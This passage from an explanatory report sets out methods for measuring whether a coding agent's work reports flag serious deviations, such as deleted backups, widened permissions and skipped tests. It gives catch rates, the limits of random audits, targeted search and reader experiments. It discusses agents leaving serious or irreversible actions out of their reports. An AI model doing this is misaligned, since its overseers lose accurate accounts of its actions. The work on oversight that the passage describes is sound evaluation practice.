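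The agent has caught 85% of the serious deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 90%. This interval assumes that the runs are independent. If the company repeated the same 20 situations ten times each, it would learn less about how the agent handles new ones.

Of the 500 flags, 170 (34%) are material, so users read about three flags for every serious deviation they learn about. At an average of 2.5 flags per report, that seems a light burden. If the agent had flagged all 8,000 items, only 2.5% of its flags would have been material, but a company that looked only at the share of serious deviations caught would prefer that agent because it would have caught all of them.

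The overall figure can also hide a weakness. If the company planted five kinds of deviation 40 times each, the 170 successes might break down as follows.

| Planted deviation | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted backup | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| Wider permissions | 38 of 40 | 95% |
| Renamed public field | 37 of 40 | 93% |
| Changed rounding rule | 30 of 40 | 75% |
| Skipped test | 25 of 40 | 63% |

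This agent reports deletions fairly reliably, but not skipped tests. With only 40 runs of each kind, the true rate at which it reports skipped tests could plausibly be from 47% to 76%. Even a 76% rate would justify having the software list skipped tests automatically.

### What a random audit can miss

A planted test covers only the deviations someone thought to plant, so the company should also inspect what the agent leaves out of reports on real work. Checking unflagged items at random is one way to do this, but it can be falsely reassuring, as the 200 runs show.

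The agent left 7,500 items unflagged, and 30 of them, or one in 250, were serious. A random sample of 300 unflagged items would contain 1.2 of these misses on average. But each miss has a 96% chance of being left out of the sample, so there is about a 29% chance (0.96³⁰) that an auditor would check all 300 items and find nothing wrong.

An auditor who found no misses in a sample of 300 could conclude only, at the usual 95% level, that the 7,500 items contain no more than 73 misses. An agent that flagged 170 serious deviations and missed 73 would have caught only 70% of them. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the 30 actual misses, the auditor would have to check about 710 items, which would take nearly 12 hours at a minute each.

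Potentially serious actions are also rare in real work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* covers 355,942 actions by coding agents, of which 1,148 (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. A random sample of 300 actions would contain about one of these, while a text search for the pattern finds all 1,148.

Auditors should therefore concentrate on the places where serious items are likely. Suppose a search for deletions, permission changes and skipped tests picks out 600 of the 7,500 unflagged items, and these include 24 of the 30 misses. If the auditor checks 150 of the 600 at random, the sample will contain six misses on average. Scaling six in 150 up to the full 600 gives 24, the correct number.

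The auditor can use the other 150 checks to sample the remaining 6,900 items, which contain six misses. The sample will contain none of them about 88% of the time, and a clean result would be consistent with as many as 136 misses. Sampling is still worthwhile because a search finds only the kinds of deviation that someone thought to search for. If the sample includes a new kind, the auditor can add it to the search, and the company can plant it in the next test.

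An audit of this size can uncover examples of serious items that an agent left out, but a clean result doesn't show that the agent leaves out none. Planted deviations give a much better estimate of how often the agent misses deviations of the same kinds, because the company doesn't have to find them first.

### Whether readers act on the flags

Even a correct flag doesn't help if the reader ignores it. To test whether readers act on flags, the company can give each reader one report and ask them to handle the work as they normally would. Half the readers should get the agent's report, and the other half should get the same report without the flag for the planted deviation. The second group shows how many people would have found the problem anyway. Some reports should come from runs with nothing serious in them, to show how often flags lead to needless work.

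The company should measure what readers do, since they are often confident when they have missed something. It shouldn't tell them that it planted a deviation, because they would look harder than usual. It would need about 90 readers in each group to detect a rise from 50% to 70% in the share who act correctly. The Microsoft studies of agents' traces had 12 participants each.

Models can replace human readers for part of this work. At the end of 30 successful repairs, a model answering Xu and colleagues' questions scored 57% with only the reports and 92% with the full record. Testing with a model is a cheap way to find omissions and vague wording, but it is much less useful for measuring dilution, because a model won't get bored and stop reading partway through, as a person might.

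The company can then combine the two results. If 70% of readers act on the flag for a planted deviation, the 170 flags lead to action in 119 of the 200 runs, or about 60%. If the agent flagged 95% of serious deviations instead of 85%, this would rise to 133 runs. Rewriting the flags so that 85% of readers act on them would raise it to about 145, even if the agent's judgement did not improve.
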